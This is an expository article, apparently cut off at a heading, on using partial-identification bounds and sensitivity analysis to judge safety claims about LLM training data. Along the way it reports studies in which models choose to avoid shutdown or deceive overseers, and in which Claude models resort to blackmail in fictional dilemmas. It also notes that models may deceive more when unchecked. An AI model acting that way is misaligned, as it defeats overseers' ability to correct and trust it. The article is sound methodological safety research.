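# Safety Guarantees About Training Data When Its Causal Structure Is Only Partly Known

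## Training data as a cause, and what is usually unknown about it

Training data is the material from which a machine-learning model learns. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of it is text. Training starts with a huge collection of web pages, books and code (pretraining), then uses smaller sets of example conversations and graded tasks to turn the model into an assistant (post-training). Developers choose this material, and they and outside auditors make causal claims about it: that a filter prevented a behaviour, that certain documents caused it, or that no small set of documents could have caused it. They seldom know everything the data contains, where it came from, or how its parts interact, so the evidence often supports only a range of possible effects rather than a single number. Since the 1990s, economists have developed methods,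 known as partial identification, for computing such ranges. A safety claim that holds across the whole range deserves more trust than one that holds only at a favourable point in it.

### From a claim to a causal question

The claim that removing a certain category of text made a model less likely to deceive is too vague to check. It doesn't specify the training recipe, the exact change to the data, the outcome measured, or the basis for comparison.

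The training recipe is everything a developer controls in making a model: the data, the architecture, the order of the material, the random seeds (numbers that determine the model's starting point and how its data is shuffled) and the post-training. The treatment is the removal of the text, and the comparison is with a second model made from the same recipe with the text left in. The outcome is a disposition, meaning a model's tendency to behave a certain way across a stated range of situations, measured as a rate. "Less likely to deceive" has no definite meaning until someone states the situations.

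Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filled in all four in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI systems and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. These documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining text. They then gave both models questions that each posed a dilemma and offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving an overseer. They wrote the misaligned option to be tempting. On 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On another 1,503 questions from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

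The meaning of the 14 points depends on details that the short claim omits. Tice and colleagues kept the two datasets the same size by repeating documents that had passed the filter, so they measured the effect of replacing AI-related text with more copies of other text. The effect of a change in the data also depends on the rest of the training recipe. When they added synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs to the unfiltered data, about 1% of the total, the misaligned rate on the article questions rose from 45% to 51%. But after all the models had gone through the same post-training, the model trained with those documents had a lower misaligned rate than the unfiltered baseline.

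The comparison is the easiest part of a causal claim to leave out. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason some of Anthropic's Claude models resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. They write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". Their experiment compared a model trained on 14 million tokens of new stories, in which an AI behaves well, with a model that skipped this step. The new stories significantly reduced misalignment. This is evidence about the effect of adding good stories, but the claim about science fiction requires a comparison with a model that never saw the science fiction, and the two effects may differ. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%, far more than removing the existing text about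 AI did.

### Potential outcomes and the recipe-specific effect

Statisticians define a treatment's effect as the difference between two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result that would occur with the treatment, and Y(0), the result that would occur without it. Any one training run shows only one of the two, since the developer either filtered the data or did not. The economist Manski (2026), in *Acceptance speech*, lists the same problem for people among the prominent missing-data problems of his field, because nobody observes the outcome of a treatment that a person did not receive.

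König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, carry the notation over to model training. For a treatment a and an outcome y, they define the recipe-specific treatment effect as

E[y(a) | recipe] − E[y(no change) | recipe]

where E is the average over whatever random variation remains under a fixed recipe. The experiment that would reveal this quantity, which they call the ideal experiment, consists of training many models with the change and many without it and comparing the averages. König and colleagues count the seeds as part of the recipe. A developer who claims that a filter works normally means that it works on average over seeds as well, and the many runs would have to vary them.

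For the filter above, the estimate is 31% − 45% = −14 percentage points, based on one model trained with the filter and one without. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, which is why there was only one per side. The estimate applies only to the recipe after the vertical bar, and the effect may differ with another architecture, scale or post-training.

### Sampling error and the identification gap

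An estimate such as −14 can be wrong because the sample was small, or because data of that kind cannot determine the true value at any sample size.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeated runs of one fine-tuning recipe (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) that differed only in the random seed. The test had 1,000 questions, which implies a sampling error of about ±3.4 percentage points. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. Sampling error shrinks with more questions, and run-to-run error shrinks with more runs. Both matter for the results above because the error bars of Tice and colleagues cover eight prompt formats but no repeated training. Run-to-run noise of about seven points could explain the whole rise from 45% to 51%, but probably not the 14-point fall. However, noise in fine-tuning is only a rough guide to noise in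 pretraining.

The other problem, identification, remains no matter how large the sample is. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Koopmans with first formally separating the two problems, in 1949. Koopmans imagined already knowing the full probability distribution of the observations, as if from an infinite sample. Anything still undecided is then a problem of identification. Manski writes that only better data helps with it, not more data of the same kind.

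Suppose an auditor tests a model in a great many conversations. Graders can judge 80% of them and find deception in 5% of those. The other 20% depend on facts that the graders cannot check. The overall rate of deception is then 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × p, where p is the rate in the unjudged conversations. Since p could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate is between 4% and 24%. Testing ten times as many conversations would leave this range 20 points wide, because graders would still be unable to judge 20% of them. To narrow the range to a single figure of 5%, the auditor would have to assume that deception is equally common in the unjudged conversations. Nothing in the data supports that assumption, and there is an obvious reason to doubt it, since a model may deceive more often when nobody can check the facts.

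A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would narrow it to one value. The identified set contains every value consistent with the data and the assumptions, here everything from 4% to 24%. Partial identification is the study of quantities whose identified set contains more than one value but not every logically possible value.

### Confounding, interference and overlap

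For a difference between two groups to equal the effect of a treatment, several conditions must hold, and training data strains all of them.

A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, so it can make them correlated even when the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Suppose an auditor compares published models and finds that those with filtered pretraining data deceive less. Developers who worry about deception are likely to filter their data and also to put more work into post-training against it. The extra post-training could then produce the difference the auditor found even if the filters did nothing. Release date could also be a confounder, since architectures and data both change over the years. König and colleagues stress that an auditor cannot tell from observational data alone whether the comparison is free of confounders. The auditor would need an experiment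 or outside knowledge of how the developers made their models.

Interference means that one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. Suppose a developer trains a model on a random half of a collection of stories about lying machines, then checks whether the model imitates those stories more than the withheld ones. All the stories act on the same parameters. If the included half taught the model to lie in general, the model will imitate the withheld stories just as readily, and the developer will find no effect even though the collection as a whole has a large one. König and colleagues remark that the literature has discussed interference little, in contrast to confounding-type problems in single-run studies.

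Overlap requires that every kind of unit had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. A blocklist violates this by design. If it removes every document with the phrase "rogue AI", an analyst with access to only that one run has no retained documents with the phrase to compare with the removed ones. Correcting for confounding makes overlap harder to achieve, because the analyst then needs both treated and untreated documents within every subgroup, such as every combination of topic, source and year.

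### What developers and auditors do not know about the data

An analyst can't repair any of these problems without knowing a good deal about the data, starting with which data the developer used. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined how much of this information developers disclose. They scored the official documents for 41 model entries from 17 families, counting one release, or several variants with shared documentation, as an entry. Their search ended on 29 August 2026. They used 24 yes-or-no indicators from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a checklist of what developers make public. The indicators cover how pretraining data was acquired and processed, its properties, computing resources, methods, dependence on other models, and overlap between training data and tests. An AI model proposed the first scores, and both researchers then checked every entry.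 The second checker worked from the first one's records, so there is no independent measure of how reliable the scoring was.

| | Open weights | Open source or reproducible | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| Mean score (out of 24) | 5.19 | 16.07 | 8.90 |
| Range of scores | 1–10 | 14–18 | 1–18 |
| Entries that met the indicator for data size | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| … for composition by domain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
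| … for composition by language | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| … for train–test overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median score was 6. Developers generally state how much data they used but rarely what it was. An outsider assessing a claim that a category of text was removed would first ask for a breakdown of the data by domain. No entry in the open-weight group, where developers publish the finished parameters but little of the development material, included this breakdown.

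Disclosure also does not build up over time. Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons between a release and the next one in its family. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven, with 38 indicators lost and 28 gained. Meta's report on Llama 1 named its data sources and gave their proportions, but the later Llama reports have no equivalent. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both score 17, but OLMo 3 lost three indicators and gained three others. A lost indicator means only that the later release's documents do not meet the requirement; a partial report on test overlap, for example, earned no credit. The figures probably overstate disclosure across the field, because a technical report was normally required for inclusion and the sample has no models with secret weights. Membership tests, which are meant to detect whether a finished model was trained on a given document, do not reliably provide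 the missing information.

Developers can have all of their training data and still not know what it contains. Nobody can read 500 billion tokens, so developers label them with keyword lists or automatic classifiers, and each labelling error becomes an error in the treatment. A blocklist of the kind Tice and colleagues used would fail to remove a story about a scheming machine if the story contained none of the listed terms. Earlier corpus audits reviewed by Islam and Zaman found unexpected sources and test questions in one large web corpus and mislabelled languages in multilingual ones.

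Lineage, the record of which source or model produced a piece of training data, is often missing as well. Tice and colleagues have it for their synthetic documents because they generated almost 15 million of them with six named models. Text from the open web usually has no such record. Without it, an auditor who finds a thousand similar documents cannot tell whether they came from a thousand authors or from one model repeating a pattern. Dependence on other models was also one of the three indicators that OLMo 3 lost.

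Finally, the usefulness of a document can depend on what else was in the training data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore treats groups of documents as potentially redundant or complementary. If a model can learn the same trick from either of two documents, removing one changes nothing, but removing both removes the trick. If one document explains a cipher and another uses it, neither may have any effect alone. An analyst who scores each document separately and adds up the scores gets both cases wrong. Retraining on every combination is infeasible because even 30 documents have more than a billion subsets.

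### Substitutes for the ideal experiment

König and colleagues group researchers' substitutes for the ideal experiment into three strategies. Each requires less computation but relies on an assumption.

The best-known approach is to run the experiment on small proxy models. With enough runs, the comparison among the small models is sound, but the researcher has to assume that the effect is the same at full scale or changes predictably with scale. Sometimes this works very well. The developers of one 67-billion-parameter model predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth of the computing. But most such successes concern the pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and König and colleagues cite work in which small-scale conclusions about data selection no longer held once other training settings changed. Experiments on small models also can't measure how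 data affects a behaviour that emerges only in larger ones, and elaborate deception may well be an example.

Researchers can also use a proxy for the treatment. To study how pretraining on some text affects a model, they typically fine-tune a finished model on that text, which requires assuming that both kinds of training have the same effect. In privacy research, this assumption is often false. Fine-tuning experiments overstate how much private data leaks because they repeat the text several times, whereas pretraining may include it only once, early on, and the model then tends to forget it.

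Comparing released models needs almost no computing and studies them at full scale, but it assumes that no hidden factor affected both the data choices and the behaviour. That assumption is hard to defend when developers disclose so little, because nobody can adjust for a difference between two datasets that neither developer described. Selective publication distorts the comparison further, since some developers privately test many variants on a benchmark and publish the best score. Pooling many model families gives an average effect, which may differ from the effect for the training recipe in question.

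The analysis of a single run treats documents as the units and compares the model's behaviour towards those inside the training set with its behaviour towards those outside it. It assumes that the two groups were alike to begin with and that there is no interference between documents. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) rerun part of the training. They choose test questions, find the training documents that match them, edit those documents, and retrain saved intermediate versions of the model on the edited text. In case studies on factual knowledge and gender bias, they found that existing methods for locating the relevant documents did not fully explain the model's abilities or biases. The edit is a real intervention, but applying the result to a full training run assumes that partial retraining has the same effect.

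### Guarantees that survive

Every feasible study design relies on at least one assumption, and some of these assumptions cannot be tested. The defensible result is therefore often a set of possible values, called the identified set. A developer can still guarantee a statement if it is true for every value in that set.

In the invented audit above, the deception rate lay between 4% and 24%. The claim that the model deceives in fewer than 30% of these conversations is true across that whole range. The claim of "fewer than 10%" is not, although it is true at the convenient value of 5%. The same test applies to effects. If the identified set for a filter's effect ran from −14 to −2 percentage points (again invented), the claim that the filter reduced deception would pass, but the size of the reduction would remain uncertain. If the set ran from −14 to +3, the claim would fail. Most of that range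 is favourable, but an identified set does not show which of its values are more probable.

Masten and Poirier (2018) formalize the idea in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*. They write δ for how far the analyst relaxes the starting assumptions, Θ(δ) for the resulting identified set, and C for the set of values at which the conclusion is true. The conclusion holds under δ when Θ(δ) is nonempty and lies entirely inside C. An empty identified set means that the data contradict the assumptions, and any statement is true at every point of an empty set. Without the nonempty requirement, a developer could therefore guarantee anything by making assumptions that the data contradict.

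A developer who gives a guarantee therefore has to state its assumptions. Stronger assumptions shrink the identified set, so more statements can be guaranteed, but they also give others less reason to believe the conclusion, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. With finite data, the ends of the set have to be estimated. A developer who promises a rate below 30% because the estimated upper end is 24% needs to know that sampling error could not have lowered that estimate by six points.

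## Worst-case bounds and the assumptions that narrow them

The invented audit was missing one number, the deception rate in conversations that nobody could judge, but estimating an effect involves two missing numbers. Suppose an auditor compares developers that filter their pretraining data with developers that do not. The auditor cannot observe how the filtered models would have behaved without a filter, or how the unfiltered models would have behaved with one. A worst-case bound is calculated by giving those two numbers the most extreme values they could have. Manski derived these bounds for treatment effects in 1990, and they make a good baseline because they require so few assumptions.

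### Bounds from the data alone

In an invented industry, 40% of developers filter. An auditor tests every model and finds an average misbehaviour rate of 0.10 among the filtered models and 0.30 among the unfiltered ones. Filtering is the treatment, so Y(1) is a model's misbehaviour rate with a filter and Y(0) its rate without one. Let a be the average rate that the unfiltered models would have had with a filter, and b the average rate that the filtered models would have had without one. Across the whole industry,

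E[Y(1)] = 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × a

E[Y(0)] = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × b

and the effect of filtering is the difference between them:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = −0.14 + 0.60a − 0.40b

The auditor knows only that a and b lie between 0 and 1. The identified set for the effect therefore runs from −0.54, when a = 0 and b = 1, to 0.46, when a = 1 and b = 0. Both bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without more data or stronger assumptions, because each is the true effect in some possible industry that matches everything the auditor saw.

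The width of this interval is 1, and it would be 1 for any other numbers. If a share q of developers filter, moving a from 0 to 1 changes the effect by 1 − q, and moving b from 0 to 1 changes it by q, which adds up to 1. Before seeing any data, the auditor knew that the effect was between −1 and 1, so the data cut the range in half. Testing more models would make the estimates of 0.10 and 0.30 more precise but would not change the width.

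The interval also always includes zero, because the auditor sees only one potential outcome for each model and cannot rule out that the other is the same. If the two are the same for every model, filtering has no effect. In the example, this means a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, and the formula gives 0. Even if every filtered model behaved perfectly and every unfiltered model misbehaved in every test, the interval would run from −1 to 0, since the developers who filtered might have built well-behaved models anyway. Without further assumptions, such a comparison can therefore never support a guarantee that filtering helped.

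Worst-case bounds can be wide even in large, well-run studies. In *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials*, Swanson, Holme and colleagues (2015) computed these bounds for a Norwegian trial of bowel-cancer screening with 98,792 participants. Without any assumptions, they could only place the effect of screening on the ten-year risk of bowel cancer between −10 and +90 percentage points.

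People often call worst-case bounds "no-assumption" bounds, but they rest on three assumptions. First, the outcome must have a known minimum and maximum. A rate has both, but a quantity such as financial damage has no maximum, so the method can't bound it. Second, "filtering" must mean the same thing for every developer, although real developers use different filters. Third, one developer's choice must not affect another developer's model. This assumption fails if one company trains on text that another company's model wrote.

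The observed rates of 0.10 and 0.30 also have to be right, which is a real concern when language models do the grading. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies rates estimated from the verdicts of several language models, or of one model asked repeatedly, when the graders may make the same mistakes. Without further restrictions, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 1, even if we assume that true cases tend to get more positive verdicts than false ones. Outside calibration of the graders' scores narrows this range. Without it, an auditor would have to replace both observed rates with ranges, which would widen the bounds on the effect again.

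### Monotone selection and monotone response

Some values in the interval are implausible. At −0.54, every filtered model would have misbehaved in all tests without its filter, though these models now misbehave in only 10% of tests on average. At 0.46, a filter would have made every unfiltered model misbehave in all tests. An auditor can rule out such extremes without claiming to know a and b exactly.

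One way is to assume something about which developers filter. Under monotone treatment selection, the developers who filter would have models that behave no worse on average than other developers' models, whichever policy everyone followed:

E[Y(t) | developer filters] ≤ E[Y(t) | developer does not filter], for t = 0 and t = 1

Here a low outcome is good, but Manski and Pepper (2008) reverse the inequality in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* because they consider outcomes such as wages, where people who choose more schooling would probably earn more anyway.

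If everyone filtered (t = 1), the models of developers who don't filter now would do no better than the 0.10 of those who do, so a is at least 0.10. If nobody filtered (t = 0), the models of developers who filter now would do no worse than 0.30, so b is at most 0.30. The lowest possible effect becomes −0.14 + 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.20. The highest is still 0.46, because the assumption allows a = 1 and b = 0, so the identified set is now −0.20 to 0.46.

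The new lower end equals the raw difference between the groups, 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. A developer who reports this gap as the benefit of filtering is therefore reporting the largest benefit that monotone selection permits. If careful developers are the ones who filter, some of the gap is due to their care.

The monotone selection assumption fails if developers filter because their earlier models misbehaved. A company whose last model deceived its users has more reason to filter than one whose models have always behaved well. Suppose the filtering companies' models would have misbehaved at a rate of 0.60 without filters, and the other companies' models at a rate of 0.05 with them (both figures are invented). The effect would then be −0.14 + 0.03 − 0.24 = −0.35, which is outside the interval that monotone selection gave. An error in this direction understates the benefit of filtering. The claim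 that filtering helps would still hold, but a regulator who relied on the −0.20 to decide that filters were not worth their cost would be misled.

Monotone treatment response is the assumption that filtering never raises misbehaviour, so Y(1) ≤ Y(0) for every model. The unfiltered models would then have had a misbehaviour rate of at most 0.30 with a filter, and the filtered models would have had a rate of at least 0.10 without one. The highest possible effect becomes −0.14 + 0.18 − 0.04 = 0. Together with monotone selection, this bounds the effect between −0.20 and 0.

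This assumption is strong because it must hold for every model under every training recipe in the industry, and exceptions are easy to think of. A model that has read about deception may be better at recognising it, or easier to train not to deceive. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a model trained with extra documents about misbehaving AIs had a lower misalignment rate after post-training than the baseline.

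The statement "filtering did not raise misbehaviour" holds across the whole set from −0.20 to 0, but only because the auditor assumed it. The upper limit of 0 comes from that assumption, not from the data. Since the set includes 0, the auditor can't guarantee that filtering reduced misbehaviour.

| Assumption | Possible a | Possible b | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.54 to 0.46 |
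| Monotone selection | 0.10 to 1 | 0 to 0.30 | −0.20 to 0.46 |
| Monotone response | 0 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 1 | −0.54 to 0 |
| Both | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 | −0.20 to 0 |
| No confounding | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

*Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) describes the output of this kind of analysis as a menu of estimates, each with its own assumptions. Further down the table here, the answers get more precise and the assumptions get harder to defend. This is Manski's law of decreasing credibility, though it is more a caution than a law because it gives no way to measure credibility. An auditor should still publish the whole table, so that readers can choose the row whose assumptions they accept. A reader who rejects monotone response can use the range −0.20 to 0.46, and one who rejects every assumption can use the first row.

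Manski and Pepper warn against confusing the two monotone assumptions, which is a real risk here because "filtering goes with better behaviour" could mean that better developers filter (selection) or that filters improve models (response). Evidence for selection would come from how companies decide to filter, and evidence for response from experiments on the data. The observed rates can refute the pair of assumptions but not prove it. If both held, the filtered models could not have a higher average rate than the unfiltered ones, so an auditor who found such a gap (beyond sampling error) would have to drop at least one assumption.

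A weaker assumption uses an ordered characteristic of the developers, which Manski and Pepper call a monotone instrumental variable. For example, we could assume only that models from developers with large safety teams behave no worse on average, under either policy, than models from developers with small ones. Suppose the no-assumption bounds on the misbehaviour rate without filters are 0.20 to 0.70 for small teams and 0.35 to 0.80 for large teams (invented numbers). The large-team rate can't exceed the small-team rate, so it is at most 0.70, and the small-team rate is at least 0.35. Both intervals therefore shrink to 0.35 to 0.70. If the two groups' bounds were swapped, the assumption wouldn't narrow either interval.

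How much this helps varies. Manski and Pepper, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, used men's aptitude test scores in this way to study how schooling affects wages. The scores narrowed the bounds very little by themselves, but the bounds became fairly tight when the scores were combined with monotone selection and monotone response.

With finite samples, the estimated interval tends to be narrower than the true one, as Manski and Pepper show. The analyst takes the highest of several estimated lower ends and the lowest of several estimated upper ends, so chance errors tend to push both ends inwards. Anyone giving a guarantee should correct for this error, because it makes the guarantee look safer than it is.

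### Instruments

A plain instrumental variable, or instrument, replaces the inequality with an equality. The groups it defines would have the same average outcome under any given treatment, even though they chose treatments differently. Each group gives a worst-case interval for that average, which must lie in all of the intervals.

Manski gives an example of three doctors whose patients are assumed to have the same chance of survival under a given treatment. The doctors' separate data bound that chance at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. Only values from 0.5 to 0.6 fit all three intervals. The narrowest interval, 0.4 to 0.7, adds nothing because it contains every value the other two allow, so an interval's location matters as well as its width.

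The equality is often hard to defend when the groups were not assigned at random. One doctor's patients may be sicker than another's, and a data team that filters only some corpora probably has reasons for choosing those. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the most convincing instruments come from experiments. But even in an experiment, some of those assigned to a treatment may not receive it.

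### A randomised filter that leaks

Suppose a developer trains many small models and randomly assigns each run to either a filter or no filter. Every corpus initially contains the target text. The filter removes all of it in 80% of the runs assigned to filtering and leaves some behind in the other 20%, perhaps because those corpora word the material in unusual ways. The developer then tests each trained model, which either passes or fails by misbehaving. All the numbers in this example are invented.

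| | Share of assigned runs | Share of unassigned runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, misbehaves | 0.08 | 0 |
| Clean, behaves | 0.72 | 0 |
| Contains target text, misbehaves | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Contains target text, behaves | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Misbehaviour is 0.20 in assigned runs and 0.50 in unassigned runs, a difference of −0.30. Because assignment was random, this difference is a sound estimate of the effect of using this particular filter, leaks included, and is enough to support a claim about the filter. A claim about the text requires more, because it concerns how much less models would misbehave if their data contained none of that text.

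The clean runs alone can't reliably show the effect, because the filter did not clean runs at random. Their misbehavior rate is 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.10, which suggests an effect of −0.40. But if the filter succeeds where the target text is crude and obvious, the clean runs may be the ones that would have misbehaved less anyway.

Bounds avoid the need to guess how the leaky runs would behave with clean data. The misbehaviour rate with target text in the data is 0.50, because all the unassigned runs contained target text and randomisation makes them representative of all runs. The rate with clean data is only partly known. The runs that the filter cleaned contribute 0.08 to it, and the leaky runs, a fifth of the total, would contribute between 0 and 0.20 if their data were clean. The rate with clean data therefore lies between 0.08 and 0.28, and the effect of clean data lies between 0.08 − 0.50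 = −0.42 and 0.28 − 0.50 = −0.22.

The interval's width, 0.20, is the share of runs that leaked. The whole interval is below zero, so under these assumptions the developer can guarantee that clean data reduces misbehaviour by at least 22 percentage points. The developer could also assume monotone response, which means that removing the text never makes a model worse. The leaky runs would then contribute at most the 0.12 they contribute now, and the interval would narrow to between −0.42 and −0.30.

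This case is easy because the filter leaks in one direction only. The arithmetic would be harder if some unassigned corpora also contained no target text. Balke and Pearl (1996), in *Universal Formulas for Treatment Effects from Noncompliance Data*, solved the general problem for experiments with random assignment and imperfect compliance. A run can respond to assignment in four ways: always clean, never clean, clean only if assigned, or clean only if not assigned. Its outcome can also respond to clean data in four ways, which makes 16 types of run. Nobody knows how common each type is, but the shares must add up to 1 and reproduce the observed table. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest effects consistent with those constraints.

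The result is a set of formulas, eight for the lower end and eight for the upper end, which Levis, Bonvini and colleagues (2025), in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*, write out in full. The analyst takes the highest of the lower ends and the lowest of the upper ends. For the leaky filter, the ones that decide the matter are

lower end = P(clean, misbehaves | assigned) + P(unclean, behaves | unassigned) − 1 = 0.08 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.42

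upper end = 1 − P(clean, behaves | assigned) − P(unclean, misbehaves | unassigned) = 1 − 0.72 − 0.50 = −0.22

No method can give narrower bounds without stronger assumptions or other data. MRCIEU's *bpbounds*, a free R package, calculates these bounds. Other programs derive bounds for other causal graphs, and *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes a single trained network meant to handle many kinds of causal question.

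Background information about the runs can also narrow the bounds. Levis and colleagues show that, in a randomised experiment, computing the bounds within groups of similar units and then averaging never widens them. In their invented trial, the ordinary bounds included zero and the adjusted ones did not. But if a filter leaks in only one direction, the adjustment doesn't change the bounds, because the same two formulas determine them in every group.

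### When the filter removes only part of the text

These bounds assume that the assignment is random and affects behaviour only by making the data clean. The second assumption is the exclusion restriction, which *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption of the method. Swanson and colleagues point out that in the screening trial, an invitation letter alone might have led people to take better care of their health. A filter could violate the restriction if it also deletes harmless text, or if the developer replaces the deleted text with repeated documents.

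A leaky run violates the exclusion restriction in a less obvious way. Suppose the filter removed 95% of the target text from a corpus and missed the rest. The developer records that run as unclean, the same label that an untouched corpus gets. But assignment to the filter has changed the data a great deal, and probably the model's behaviour too, without changing the label. Assignment therefore affects the outcome other than through whether the run is clean or unclean. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) finds the same problem when researchers add several treatments into one, and notes that it can also arise when they divide a continuous treatment into categories. In its linear models, the exclusion restriction fails for almost every choice of coefficients.

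"Unclean" is also too vague to define a potential outcome. Gabriel, Sachs and Sjölander (2024), in *The impact of coarsening an exposure on partial identifiability*, call a category well-defined only if every exposure inside it would give the same outcome for the same unit. In their example, patients in a trial are supposed to take 14 doses of a drug but take anywhere from none to 14. "No doses" and "all 14" are well-defined, but "some doses" may not be.

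The remedy is to compare fully clean data with wholly unfiltered data and treat partly filtered runs as a separate category. Gabriel and colleagues prove that the bounds for this comparison are the same as the Balke–Pearl bounds. In the leaky-filter example, the 0.50 came entirely from untouched corpora, and the range of 0.08 to 0.28 came from the clean runs plus a worst-case guess about the leaky ones that didn't use their observed behavior. The range of −0.42 to −0.22 for the difference therefore still holds, provided the developer claims only to compare clean with unfiltered data. Even if the meaning of "unfiltered" were in doubt, the range of 0.08 to 0.28 for the rate with clean data would still stand, which is enough to guarantee a rate below 0.30.

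Other estimates can be wrong when the filter partly cleans the leaky runs. Economists often report the effect among compliers, the units whose treatment follows their assignment, which here are the runs that the filter can clean. The usual formula divides the difference of −0.30 by 0.80, the share of runs that the filter cleaned, and gives −0.375. It assumes that the leaky runs, which misbehave at a rate of 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.60, would have misbehaved at the same rate with no filter. If partial removal instead lowered their rate from 0.90 to 0.60, the formula wrongly counts that improvement as part of the effect on the clean runs, and the complier effect is only −0.30.

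The developer could detect this from the table only in extreme cases. If assignment had no effect on the leaky runs, the unassigned runs would include runs of the same kind that behave the same way, so the share of runs that are leaky and misbehave (0.12) could not exceed the share of unassigned runs that misbehave (0.50). The first share is far below the second, and would not exceed it in the scenario with 0.90 either. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Miranda, 2026) generalises tests of this sort, which go back to Balke and Pearl. These tests can expose a bad instrument, but passing one is weak evidence that the instrument is good. A better safeguard is to measure how much target text remains in each leaky corpus.

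### Are such bounds too wide to use?

Many researchers have doubted that worst-case bounds are useful. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of people who do not answer surveys. Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. When Manski presented his early bounds at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point."

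Evidence supports the complaint. In the Norwegian trial, about a third of the people invited for screening did not attend. Among participants aged 55 to 64, the cancer risk was 1.4% without screening and somewhere between 0.7% and 35.9% with it. The upper figure assumes that everyone who stayed away would have developed cancer if screened. The effect of screening could therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to +34.5 percentage points, even though the trial as a whole showed that offering screening reduced the number of cancers. *Nonparametric bounds in two‐sample summary‐data Mendelian randomization* reports a similar problem in studies that use genes as instruments. Its bounds failed to detect two strong causal effects, and it advises against relying on such bounds unless the instrument is very strong.

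For AI safety, the trial is the more worrying comparison, since the most serious misbehaviour is usually rare. The bounds for the leaky filter were useful because half of the unfiltered models misbehaved. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that 1% of unassigned runs misbehave, that 0.2% of assigned runs are clean and misbehave, and that the filter still leaks in 20% of runs. The effect of clean data then lies between −0.8 and +19.2 percentage points. This range is 20 points wide because a fifth of the runs leaked, while clean data could lower a 1% rate of misbehaviour by at most one point.

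The analyst can narrow the range with an explicit assumption instead of going back to a single number. The upper end in the Norwegian trial assumes that screening would have given cancer to everyone who stayed away, which no doctor believes. Swanson and colleagues propose placing explicit limits on what could have happened to these people, and note that limits may be easier to justify for rare outcomes. If, for illustration, screening could at most double these people's risk, the published counts for the older group put the upper end at about +0.4 points instead of +34.5. This modest assumption removes nearly all the width, and readers can see it and dispute it. A point estimate would rest on an assumption at least as strong, but one that is harder to find.

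Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, considers the argument that clients need a single number rather than a range. False precision might do some good if the public could not cope with uncertainty, but he finds little evidence that people in general cannot. Pretending to know a number simplifies decisions but can also make them worse. His example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicted in 2017 that a health bill would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years and gave no range. He suggests publishing a low and a high figure. If the law demands a single figure, the office could choose one inside the range by a fixed rule. He also argues that people who disagree about strong assumptions can still agree on weak ones, which seems to apply to developers and their auditors.

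A common alternative is to report an effect that the data do identify, such as the complier effect. Manski objects that this gives up relevance for certainty, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. Yasenov (2026), in *Brief Overview of Treatment Effect Bounds*, more mildly treats the two approaches as answers to different questions. Manski's objection seems right for a leaky filter, because the complier effect covers only the runs that the filter was able to clean. It leaves out the corpora in which the target text was hardest to find, and in the example those corpora produced the models that misbehaved most.

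Wide bounds can still guide a choice. Under minimax regret, a rule that Manski favours, one compares the most that could be lost by wrongly choosing each option and picks the option for which that loss is smallest. With the industry data and no assumptions, filtering could raise misbehaviour by as much as 0.46, and not filtering could forgo a reduction of as much as 0.54. Filtering is therefore the better choice under this rule, but only if its cost is equivalent to less than 0.04 on the same scale. A developer could reasonably filter on that basis without being able to guarantee that filtering helps.

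## How strong a hidden cause would have to be

In the invented industry, the effect of filtering is −0.20 if nothing hidden links a developer's decision to filter with the behaviour of its models. If hidden links could have any strength, the effect could be anywhere between −0.54 and 0.46. Most people would believe something between these extremes, that hidden causes exist but their strength is limited. Sensitivity analysis expresses that belief as a number, the sensitivity parameter, which states how far an untestable assumption may fail. The analyst varies this number from "no hidden confounder" towards the worst case and notes where the conclusion stops holding.

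### Cornfield's argument about smoking

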